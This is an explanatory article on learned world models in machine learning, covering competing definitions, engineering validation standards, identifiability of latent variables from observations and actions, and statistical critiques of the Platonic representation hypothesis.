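# Learned world models and reality: telling a shared embedding from a validated model of the physical world

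## Embeddings, world models and validated models

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit its training data. In the process it forms an internal description of that data, which people often call a model of the world. It is a mistake to treat this description as the world itself because it is compact, because other networks have arrived at a similar one, or because it predicts well. Compactness and similarity to other networks are properties of networks, and good predictions show that the description matches the world only where someone has checked them. Two neighbours could draw the same simple map of their town from memory and use it to get to work every day, even if it showed a footbridge that had been demolished.

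The question matters in 2026 because investors are putting large sums into world models for robots and simulation. World Labs, which generates 3D worlds and plans to move into robotics, raised $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"*. Psibot, a Shanghai company that builds world models for robots, reached a valuation of $1.48 billion, according to Dina (2026), *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'*.

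### The basic terms

An embedding, or representation, is the vector (an ordered list) of numbers into which a network turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence. A map reference does the same for a town, with two numbers standing in for everything on the ground. Write f(x) for the embedding of an input x. The kernel of that embedding is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs. A common choice fills each cell with the inner product of two embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

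K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩

A kernel records the similarity between each pair of inputs, much as the mileage chart in a road atlas records the distance between each pair of towns. Rotating the atlas's grid would change every map reference but none of the distances. Rotating an embedding likewise leaves its kernel unchanged, since ⟨Rf(x), Rf(y)⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ for any rotation R. Researchers comparing two networks therefore usually compare how each one arranges the inputs relative to one another, rather than the raw coordinates. A kernel describes only this arrangement and doesn't include any information about what happens next.

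A world model needs a latent state, a set of internal variables that represent the condition of the world at a given moment. A cook who cannot see inside a roast estimates how done it is from the smell, the colour and the time. The latent state is like the cook's estimate, which can differ from the actual condition of the meat. Loose discussion of world models often confuses the learned latent state with the true state of the environment. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey from April 2026, uses separate symbols for them: xₜ is the hidden state of the environment at time t, oₜ is the observation, aₜ is the action, and zₜ is the learned latent state, which the model infers from past observations and actions. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Its model uses a "belief state" that an encoder derives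 from sensor readings, because an agent seldom has access to the true state outside simple settings such as chess and Go.

A world model, in the sense that serves best for judging such talk, is a learned model that predicts how the state of an environment changes, including in response to actions. People use something like one when they picture whether a sofa will turn on the landing before they lift it. Xing and colleagues write the core of it as

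s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Given a state s and an action a, the model returns a probability distribution over the next state s′.

An intervention is an action that sets part of the world to a value, rather than observing the value it takes. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing its needle down with a finger does not bring rain. A model fitted only to weather records could forecast rain well from the needle, but those records may contain no evidence that the needle stops predicting rain when someone pushes it.

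### The dispute over "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived it, but researchers still don't agree on what such a model has to contain or how to detect one.

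*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no definition of "world model" is universally accepted. In model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent practises inside a learned copy of its environment, the term has the fairly exact meaning of a transition model combined with a reward predictor. Elsewhere, people apply it to video generators that don't represent actions, to language models and to simulators for medicine or climate. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object called world models, including video predictors, interactive simulators and engines for making synthetic data. This ambiguity does practical harm because a paper can switch between judging a model by how its output looks and by how useful it is.

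Definitions of a world model differ. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, Nvidia defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate video of it, while Hafner and his colleagues emphasize action-conditioned prediction of latent representations rather than raw observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a world model a "compression modeling" of how the physical world passes from state to state, under limited computing resources. That definition includes neither actions nor a standard of accuracy. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), wants "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of particular entities, much like those in a physics engine. The same work describes Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that does not act on the world. Its world model would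 form theories from evidence and give several possible answers with a probability for each.

Whether chatbots already have a world model depends partly on which of these definitions one uses. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa says that a large language model in a way "already has a very good world model", though nobody really understands how it works. According to Quanta Magazine's article, today's systems appear to have learned "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole. Such a bag does not count as a world model under Marcus's definition, however well it performs, though good performance may be enough under a looser one. Whether the rules do form a consistent whole is a factual question that can be tested.

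Xing and colleagues argue for a demanding definition. The primary goal of a world model, they write, is "simulating all actionable possibilities of the real world for purposeful reasoning and acting". An agent would propose several sequences of actions, run each one through the model, score the outcomes against its goal and then act. This has the merit of ruling out a system that only makes handsome video. But it describes a goal, with no measure of how near a given model has come to it, and an agent could run thought experiments all day in a world that does not exist. (Xing and colleagues also propose an architecture of their own, called PAN, and the definition leads up to it.)

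Chu and colleagues prefer to grade capabilities. Their three levels, with the conditions that mark each one, are these:

| Level | What the model does | What it has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Predictor | Predicts one step ahead, with or without actions | Accuracy over one or a few steps under the training distribution; no promise about longer runs |
| L2 Simulator | Chains steps into a long run under a chosen sequence of actions | The run stays usable; a change of action changes the outcome in a stable and sensible direction; the outcome respects the laws of the domain |
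| L3 Evolver | Revises itself when its predictions fail | It traces failures to causes from evidence; it keeps the repair; the repair passes tests before general use |

The middle row is the relevant one here. Chu and colleagues point out that none of its three conditions implies the others in general. A simulator can produce a coherent future that doesn't depend on the action, or one that responds to the action but breaks the laws of physics. They also say that the reliability of such runs depends on the transitions the model has learned, not on direct access to the real dynamics. Even a simulator that meets all three conditions can be wrong about the particular world it is simulating. For example, a simulated ball can obey Newton's laws throughout and still land in the wrong place because the model has its mass wrong. The tests at the Evolver level don't settle whether the simulator is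 right about that world either. Chu and colleagues call these tests "governed validation", but they use the word differently from engineers, to mean checking that an update has broken nothing and is robust, as is done for software releases.

### What engineers mean by validation

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as the process of determining how accurately a model or simulation represents the real world, judged "from the perspective of the intended uses". Validation therefore comes in degrees and is relative to a use, so a claim that a model is validated is incomplete unless it names the use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes the same view. Its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) describes a terminology standard meant to help people communicate the evidence that justifies applying a model in its "context of use".

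Verification is different from validation. NASA uses the word for determining how far a model is "compliant with its requirements and specifications", meaning whether the builders built what they had designed. Suppose a programmer writes software that computes tide times for a harbour from a published formula. Verification shows that the software computes the formula correctly, while validation shows that the water in the harbour actually rises at those times. The software can pass verification and still fail validation because the formula is for another harbour forty miles up the coast.

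NASA uses the term "referent" for whatever engineers compare a model with. The referent may be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation, and the comparison is stronger evidence when the referent is closer to the real system. If developers check a kitchen robot's world model only against a physics simulator, the simulator is their referent, and they still have to show that it resembles a real kitchen. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with a referent. Training a neural network on records of the real world is, in effect, calibration on a very large scale, so a close fit to the training data is only weak evidence that the model is valid.

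In its handbook for applying the standard, NASA (2026) counts a model as validated when it meets criteria for matching the real system that the engineers set in advance, and when they understand the uncertainties in the model and its results. If they set the criteria after seeing the results, the results can bias their view of what is acceptable, especially when money or time is short. Agreement at one set of inputs is only "point validation". Engineers want a domain of validation, the region of inputs over which the model's responses compare favourably with the referent. A user who goes outside that region has to rely on the model's underlying physics and an honest estimate of its errors. For AI models, NASA adds that the validation data must be independent of the training data.

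The handbook's example is a crude model that did well. Engineers needed to predict the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays while other parts of the station cast shadows on them. Their tool used a simplified geometry of the station and took little account of light reflected from nearby hardware. They compared its results with video stills and telemetry from orbit and found that it represented the real arrays well. The tool did not need a realistic picture of the station to predict power.

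NASA says the approach in its standard should work for most AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but may apply less to chatbots and to image and video generators. This distinction doesn't depend on what a system is called. A video generator needs extensive validation of this kind before anyone uses it to plan a robot's movements, but none to make an advertisement.

### Five claims of rising strength

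People who say that a network "has a world model" may mean any of the following:

1. The model compresses its observations.
2. It resembles other models.
3. It predicts new observations.
4. It predicts the results of actions.
5. It is a validated model: measurements have shown it accurate enough for a stated use, within a stated range of conditions.

The claims are ordered by how much someone can safely do when relying on each one. A later claim can hold without the earlier ones. For example, a harbour master can validate a tide table even though nobody can change the tide and the table need not resemble any other model. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

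A model can compress its observations well and still organize them differently from other models. Suppose one librarian catalogues books by author and another by height. Both catalogues are compact, and a reader can find any book with either, but books listed next to each other in one are scattered through the other.

Two models can resemble each other without either predicting anything. Resemblance is measured by comparing how they arrange their inputs, and an arrangement of still photographs doesn't show how things change over time. Two networks may also agree because they learned from the same pictures, including the same faults. Explanations like this are a challenge for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different aims are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

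Predicting new observations is a harder test, because the observations can contradict the model. But they often come from the same conditions as the old ones, and then the test doesn't check whether the model can predict the effects of interventions. Quanta Magazine's article describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have let it route around the obstructions, but it had learned a patchwork of conflicting guesses about individual corners. Similarly, *World Models* notes that a video generator may score well on FVD, a statistic for how closely generated clips resemble real footage, without making any predictions conditioned on actions.

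Finally, a model can predict the results of actions and still not be validated for its intended use. Its developers may have tested it only in simulation, or at a few convenient points, or without deciding beforehand how large an error would be too large. That limit depends on what the model is used for. If a model of a robot's gripper is off by five millimetres, it is accurate enough for sorting parcels, but the same model is not accurate enough for threading a needle.

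## Ask what the observations could have determined

A quantity is identifiable if the data fix its value, up to stated harmless changes such as a rotation of the axes. If they do not, several answers fit the data equally well, and a larger network or longer training will not help. Anyone judging a claim that a network has learned how the world works should therefore start by asking what its observations could have determined.

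Even a network that compressed its observations perfectly could not use them to tell apart two worlds that produce every observation with the same probability. The shortest possible code uses, on average, about −log₂ p(x) bits for an observation x that occurs with probability p(x), so the best code for one world is also the best code for the other.

### A block on a table

Suppose a camera films a wooden block sliding freely across a level table until it comes to rest. The coefficient of friction μ is 0.2. Friction pulls the block back with a force of μmg, where m is its mass and g is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the force by the mass gives the deceleration:

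a = μmg / m = μg = 0.2 × 9.8 = 1.96 m/s²

Mass cancels out of the equation for how far a sliding block travels before friction stops it, so a block that enters the picture at 2 m/s stops after 1.02 m whether its mass is 1 kg or 2 kg. If the two blocks look the same, their films match frame by frame, and even a thousand more such films would not reduce the uncertainty about the mass.

Now someone gives each block, from rest, a brief push of 2 N·s (newton-seconds, the unit of impulse). The block sets off at a speed equal to the impulse divided by its mass, and the stopping distance is v²/(2μg):

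| Mass | Speed after the push | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2 m/s | 1.02 m |
| 2 kg | 1 m/s | 0.26 m |

A single push is enough to tell the two blocks apart if someone records how hard it was. Without that record, a gentle push on a light block looks the same as a hard push on a heavy one.

The films leave more than the mass open. They fix the product μg but neither factor, so a block with a friction coefficient of 1.21 would slide in exactly the same way on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s². Most viewers would dismiss the Moon, but they would be using knowledge from outside the films. A network trained on other pictures might likewise guess the mass from the look of the wood, and would be wrong about a hollow block. (Researchers test trained models with scenes that look alike but differ physically for just this reason.)

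Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) make the general point in *I Act Therefore I Am* using an observation map, a function that turns the state of the world into what the sensors record. If this map is not invertible, different states can produce the same observation, so in general the exact state cannot be recovered.

### What a predictive code can drop

A network can also discard information that reaches its sensors. Suppose each film opened with a shot of the block on a kitchen scale. The camera would record the reading, but keeping it would not help a network that only had to predict the slide, because position and velocity would be enough.

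Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives a precise account of this kind of forgetting. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and gives out observations. Its interface is the complete list of probabilities for every sequence of observations, given every sequence of actions. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions whatever happens next:

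h ~ h′ if Pr(future observations | h, future actions) = Pr(future observations | h′, future actions) for every future

A machine with one state for each class of equivalent histories is the smallest possible predictive transducer. A transducer is predictive if its states hold no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations give. In the smallest one, the states don't record differences between histories that have no effect on later observations.

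The information the machine can safely discard depends on the actions available. If it can only watch, histories that begin with readings of 1 kg and 2 kg are equivalent once the scale is gone. Being able to push the blocks makes the histories different, because the same push would send the blocks different distances. Training a network only on watching therefore does not reward it for retaining the mass, even if the reading was visible.

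### The same fit with different variables

Even if every physical variable reaches the sensors and matters for prediction, a network can describe the world in variables that differ from the physical ones. The classic setting for this problem is independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as two people's voices from recordings made by two microphones. If each microphone adds the voices in fixed proportions, this can work unless the sources follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixtures are nonlinear, the sources are in general not identifiable without further assumptions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) count this result among the field's classics in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*.

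It is easy to construct an example. Take two independent variables z₁ and z₂, each with a standard bell curve, so that together they form a round cloud of points. Turn every point about the centre through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre:

T(z) = R(π‖z‖) z

Here R is a rotation and ‖z‖ is the distance of z from the origin. Each ring of points rotates onto itself, so the cloud keeps its shape, and the new coordinates are still two independent bell-curve variables. But each new coordinate depends on both old ones. If a camera turns z into an image x = g(z), the same image is also g(T⁻¹(z̃)), where z̃ = T(z). The two descriptions give every image the same probability. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this twist as one of its test cases.

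Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which each learned variable follows one factor in the world, such as an object's position or colour, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If a world has two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many generative models (recipes for producing the observations) give the same distribution of observations from entangled variables. A representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for another, and a learner that sees only the observations cannot tell which model produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help.

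The theorem establishes that successful disentangling must depend partly on assumptions about the data and the method. It does not show that disentangling always fails in practice, because it concerns arbitrary data sets, and real ones may have structure that favours the right variables. It also covers only latent variables that are independent of one another, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a similar result for dependent ones as likely. When a developer reports that a network has found the true variables, it is fair to ask which assumptions made that possible.

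### When joint-embedding prediction recovers the latent variables

Klindt and colleagues state their assumptions exactly. They study LeJEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting one embedding from another instead of predicting pixels. It trains on pairs of related views, such as two frames of a video. Training pulls the embeddings of each pair together while keeping the overall distribution of embeddings Gaussian, which stops the network from giving every input the same embedding.

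They consider worlds with N latent variables that satisfy these conditions:

- The latent variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
- Both views in a pair come from the same overall distribution.
- Each variable changes by a fixed rule plus independent noise: z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ.

The recovery theorem adds that z is a standard Gaussian and that the rule is linear:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

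The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the two views correlate, and η is standard Gaussian noise independent of z. Let h(z) be the embedding that the network ends up with when the true latent state is z. If the embeddings have a standard Gaussian distribution in N dimensions, then

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

and equality holds exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A network that reaches the minimum has therefore recovered all the latent variables up to that one ambiguity.

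The proof splits each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of the variance w₁, w₂, w₃ and onwards that add up to 1. The correlation between the two views is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

If ρ is 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 across the pair, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. Any bend in the representation lowers the correlation and raises the loss, so pairs of views can rule out the twisted cloud, while single snapshots can't.

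Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the three listed conditions, this guarantee of linear recovery holds only if the latent variables are Gaussian. They argue that variables relevant to a task often combine many small effects and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution, but concede that one cannot tell from observations alone whether real latent variables are Gaussian.

The theorem does not apply to the films of the block. The network can reach the minimum only if different latent states give different observations, so it cannot recover a mass that does not affect the picture. A single frame does not show the speed either, so x would have to be a short clip to include it. The slide also breaks the condition that both views come from the same distribution, because the block is always slower in the later view.

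Klindt and colleagues showed how much the choice of data matters using Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints that the network sees only in pictures. They measured recovery by R², the share of the variation that a linear map accounts for, where 1 is perfect. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When they used recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5. With consecutive frames, the embedding gave the first joint's angle with an R² of 0.71 but contained almost no linear information about the second. The recordings broke several assumptions, so the experiment does not isolate the cause, but the arm and the rendering were the same in both cases. They recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk.

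The theorem also assumes that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the world has latent variables, a number nobody knows in practice. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) warns that when the embedding has far more dimensions, making it Gaussian does not by itself determine which part carries the recovered variables. When the embedding has too few dimensions, some variables are lost. In tests with eight latent variables, Klindt and colleagues found that a smaller embedding kept as many as it had room for and recovered the rest poorly.

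Whether the leftover rotation matters depends on how the embedding is used. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner finds the same plan at the same cost in the rotated variables if rotation does not change its costs, as with the straight-line distance to a goal. *DSReg* (2026) describes uses that need more than this, such as a controller that moves one object or a monitor that tracks one factor. These need a single variable of the world, which a rotation can spread across the whole embedding. *DSReg* proposes a method that recovers the variables individually, up to their order and signs.

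### What the recorded actions can settle

Klindt and colleagues leave the effects of actions to be learned separately. Zhang and colleagues take up that problem for worlds with Gaussian latent states and linear dynamics:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise

The matrix A describes what the world does by itself, and B describes what the action does to it. Suppose there is one variable, A = 1 and B = 1, and the person collecting the data always chooses a = −0.5z. The next state is then 0.5z, apart from the noise. A model with A = 0.5 and B = 0 predicts the same next state, although the action has no effect in that model. Recording the actions doesn't help tell the two models apart, because the state always determined the action.

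Zhang and colleagues therefore require that, when the state is held fixed, the actions still vary in every direction an action can take. They also require the least predictable latent direction to be more predictable than any nonlinear distortion of the others. If the most predictable direction scores 0.9 on their scale, the least predictable must score more than 0.9², or 0.81. When both conditions hold and the observation map is invertible, a network that minimizes the training loss recovers A, B and the latent state, up to one shared rotation.

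If the actions vary only a little, the model can look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues show that an error in the response to a rarely varied action adds little to the training loss but can become large when someone varies that action more. The possible amplification of the error is inversely proportional to the variance of the actions in their least varied direction. If that variance falls to a hundredth, the amplification can be a hundred times as great without showing up in the training loss.

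Liu and colleagues study when a network can recover each cause separately, rather than only up to a rotation. With d latent variables, their theorem requires 2d + 1 actions that change how the world works in sufficiently different ways, or five actions for two variables. Each variable then responds to the actions in its own pattern, which a mixture of variables could not reproduce. The theorem again requires an invertible observation map. It also does not fix the scale of each variable, so a network could recover a quantity that rises with mass, but converting it into kilograms would still require a set of weighed blocks.

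### What a capable agent must contain

A different kind of theorem starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals. They assume that the agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, whose rules do not change and in which every state can be reached from every other. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

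|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method estimates P from the agent's choices, much as one might work out a gambler's beliefs from a series of bets. The agent can pursue either of two goals: that an action has a certain result at most k times in n tries, or more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first when k is near the number of times it should expect the result, so the value of k at the switch, divided by n, is an estimate of P. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.5 on goals of up to 201 sub-goals determine P to within about 0.07.

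This is a strong result about dynamics, but it leaves gaps. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, even an agent with δ = 0 and the same 201 sub-goals could be off by about 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain any model. The theorem also doesn't determine which of two variables in the same time step causes the other, such as a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer. If an agent has shown competence only in a simulator, the theorem guarantees only that it has a model of the simulator.

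The assumption that the agent sees everything is the most important one here. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it and also allows agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states and the agent has to know the hidden probabilities to choose well. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, an agent judged only on how well it predicts films of freely sliding blocks could score perfectly without knowing the mass of any of them.

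### Whether equivalent machines share a structure

In the work on transducers, Cifuentes asks whether machines with the same behaviour must share a common core. One simple machine alternates between outputting 0 and 1 when told to continue, and freezes when told to stay. Two hidden states are enough for this. A machine with four states can do it too, and merging its extra states gives the smaller machine. But some simple interfaces have no common core, even when a margin of error is allowed.

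The answer is better for two restricted kinds of transducer. Linear transducers keep their state as a vector and update it with matrices. For a given interface, the smallest one is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. When the interface has finite rank (roughly, when a finite vector is enough), a small change in behaviour produces only a small change in structure. Predictive transducers also have a unique smallest form, but two of them can behave almost identically overall and still differ greatly in structure, because their predictions diverge after some very rare event. Cifuentes restores stability by comparing their predictions after every possible history, however unlikely.

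Cifuentes presents these results as theoretical support for the Platonic representation hypothesis, assuming that networks contain machines of this sort. But the common core comes entirely from the interface, meaning the actions and observations. The hypothesis's own derivation also starts from observations and how often they occur together. Two networks trained on the films of the block could converge on the same core, which would contain no information about mass.

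### Questions to ask of a data set

Observations cannot show the effect of a variable that never changes. If every film shows the same table, the block's deceleration is always 1.96 m/s², and a network can treat that number as a constant of nature. It would then predict that a block launched at 2 m/s on ice slides 1.02 m, when with a friction coefficient of 0.05 the block would slide 4.08 m. Variables that always change together cause a similar problem. If all the 2 kg blocks are red and all the 1 kg blocks are blue, a network can learn that red blocks stop sooner after a push, and the data will not contradict it.

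Listing the quantities that the relevant physics depends on, and how each could affect a recording, shows which ones the sensors miss. Mass has no effect on a film of free sliding, but a scale under the table would register 9.8 N for a 1 kg block and 19.6 N for a 2 kg block. When the sensors miss a quantity, another sensor may help more than a million more films.

**Which actions were never taken?** Zhang and colleagues' condition concerns variation in actions within the same state. Checking it means comparing situations that are nearly alike to see whether the recorded actions differ, so counting how often each action occurs is not enough. Careful drivers almost always brake at a red light, so a log of their driving can contain thousands of hours of braking but hardly any evidence of what happens when a car doesn't brake at a red light.

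## Measure how alike two models' embeddings are

Networks that learn from the same world tend to have somewhat similar embeddings, even though the same observations often fit several descriptions and the embeddings could in principle be quite different. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks in general are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". For example, a photograph of a street and a written description of it both record the same events. If the hypothesis is right, a good model of photographs and a good model of sentences should arrange those events in much the same way.

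### Scoring shared neighbours

The main measure in this debate is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, one lists the k items with the most similar embeddings in model a, does the same for model b, and takes the share that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |Nₖᵃ(i) ∩ Nₖᵇ(i)| / k

The score is the average of sᵢ over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use captioned images and treat each image and its caption as one item.

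Suppose there are five items: a tomato, a cherry, a lemon, a red fire engine and a yellow school bus. The vision model arranges the photographs mostly by colour, and the language model arranges the captions mostly by kind of thing. With k = 2, the neighbours might be as follows, nearest first:

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
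| Tomato | fire engine, cherry | cherry, lemon | 1/2 |
| Cherry | fire engine, tomato | lemon, tomato | 1/2 |
| Lemon | school bus, cherry | cherry, tomato | 1/2 |
| Fire engine | tomato, cherry | school bus, lemon | 0 |
| School bus | lemon, cherry | fire engine, lemon | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 2, so the score is 2/5 = 0.4, which is lower than random lists would score on average. If we picked the language model's two neighbours at random from the other four items, each of the vision model's neighbours would have a 2 in 4 chance of being among them. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for n items with k neighbours each, which here is 0.5.

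The score also depends heavily on k. With k = 1 it would be 0, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. With k = 4 every list would contain all the other items, and the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned.

### The evidence of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, covering different architectures, training aims and data sets. They grouped the models by how well they did on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then measured how alike the embeddings within each group were on photographs of places. Embeddings were more alike in the groups that solved more tasks.

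They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using k = 10. They rated each language model by how few bits it needed to encode a byte of web text. The better a model compressed text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, were more similar to the language models than vision models that learn from images alone, but CLIP's similarity fell after further training to classify photographs. Language models that were more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

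In a smaller study, they derived an arrangement of colours from how often the colours occur near each other in images, and compared it with the arrangement of colour words in language models. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the layout of human colour perception.

However, the similarity between language and vision models was low. The highest score was 0.16, meaning the models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. This is well above the chance level of about 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Part of the gap comes from what captions leave out. When the researchers had a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions, the fuller versions scored higher.

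### Two ways to get a high score by accident

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) identifies two statistical faults in such comparisons. Both can make larger models look more alike when they are not.

One fault comes from width, the number of entries in an embedding. It mainly affects measures that compare whole kernels, such as linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). To compute it, subtract the average embedding from each model's embeddings and write the results as tables X and Y, with one row per item. Then

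CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This amounts to comparing the two centred kernels cell by cell. The result is 1 if one kernel is a multiple of the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The top line adds up the squared correlations between every entry of one embedding and every entry of the other. Even if the models are unrelated, these correlations are never exactly zero in a finite sample, and squaring stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling out. A survey that asks twenty people a thousand questions about food and a thousand about music will likewise turn up many chance matches. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent embeddings of widths dₓ and d_y, with standardized and uncorrelated entries, the expected sum of squared covariances is

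dₓd_y / (n − 1)

Two tables of random numbers, each with n items and width d, have a CKA of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 0.8 at a width of 4,096. The neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

The other fault comes from searching over layers. A network produces an embedding at every layer, and nobody knows beforehand which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs, even when the models are no more alike. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic models made of random numbers, where the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two.

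Their remedy is a permutation test, which measures how high the score goes when there is nothing to find:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest.
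4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their synthetic tests.
5. Put T and all the shuffled results in order. The value 95% of the way up is the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles there are 201 values, and τ is the 191st.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below the threshold.

Taking the highest score after each shuffle matters because correcting each pair of layers separately would not remove the inflation caused by searching for the best-matching pair. The correction reduces a CKA score from 0.60 to 0.20 when the threshold is 0.50, but it reduces a neighbour score only from 0.16 to 0.14 when the threshold is 0.02.

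Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, on the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. Correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of points can be made to fit another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They say that the convergence in whole-kernel measures "largely disappears", though a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, if a weaker one. These correlations describe only the trend, and a score can rise steadily with capability while remaining low.

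They propose replacing Huh and colleagues' claim with a weaker one, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, under which networks are converging on which items are near each other. The distances between items do not seem to match across networks. When they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to items close together, no similarity remained after correction.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why neighbours might match when distances do not. It treats an embedding as a sum of directions for an item's attributes, such as red, round and edible, plus noise. Two models may assign a tomato the same attributes but weight them differently. Items that share many attributes will then be neighbours in both models, although the exact distances differ.

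Bangachev and colleagues also doubt Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect, because real embeddings are far from random. They argue that wider models have more room to keep attribute directions from interfering with one another, which would make their embeddings genuinely more alike. Their objection affects the explanation more than the correction, since the permutation test shuffles real embeddings and does not assume they are random. They also found that subtracting each model's average embedding and rescaling consistently raised the scores, and that models were more alike on common words than on rare ones. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that prepared their embeddings differently or used different items.

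### What happens with more items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a problem that shuffling doesn't reveal. With only 1,024 items, a photograph's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. Two models can then agree because they have so few items to choose from. With millions of items, the models may find different but sensible nearest neighbours for a car, such as another car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

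To test this, they kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and enlarged the set they drew neighbours from, first to 1 million items and then to 15 million. Between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. With one neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

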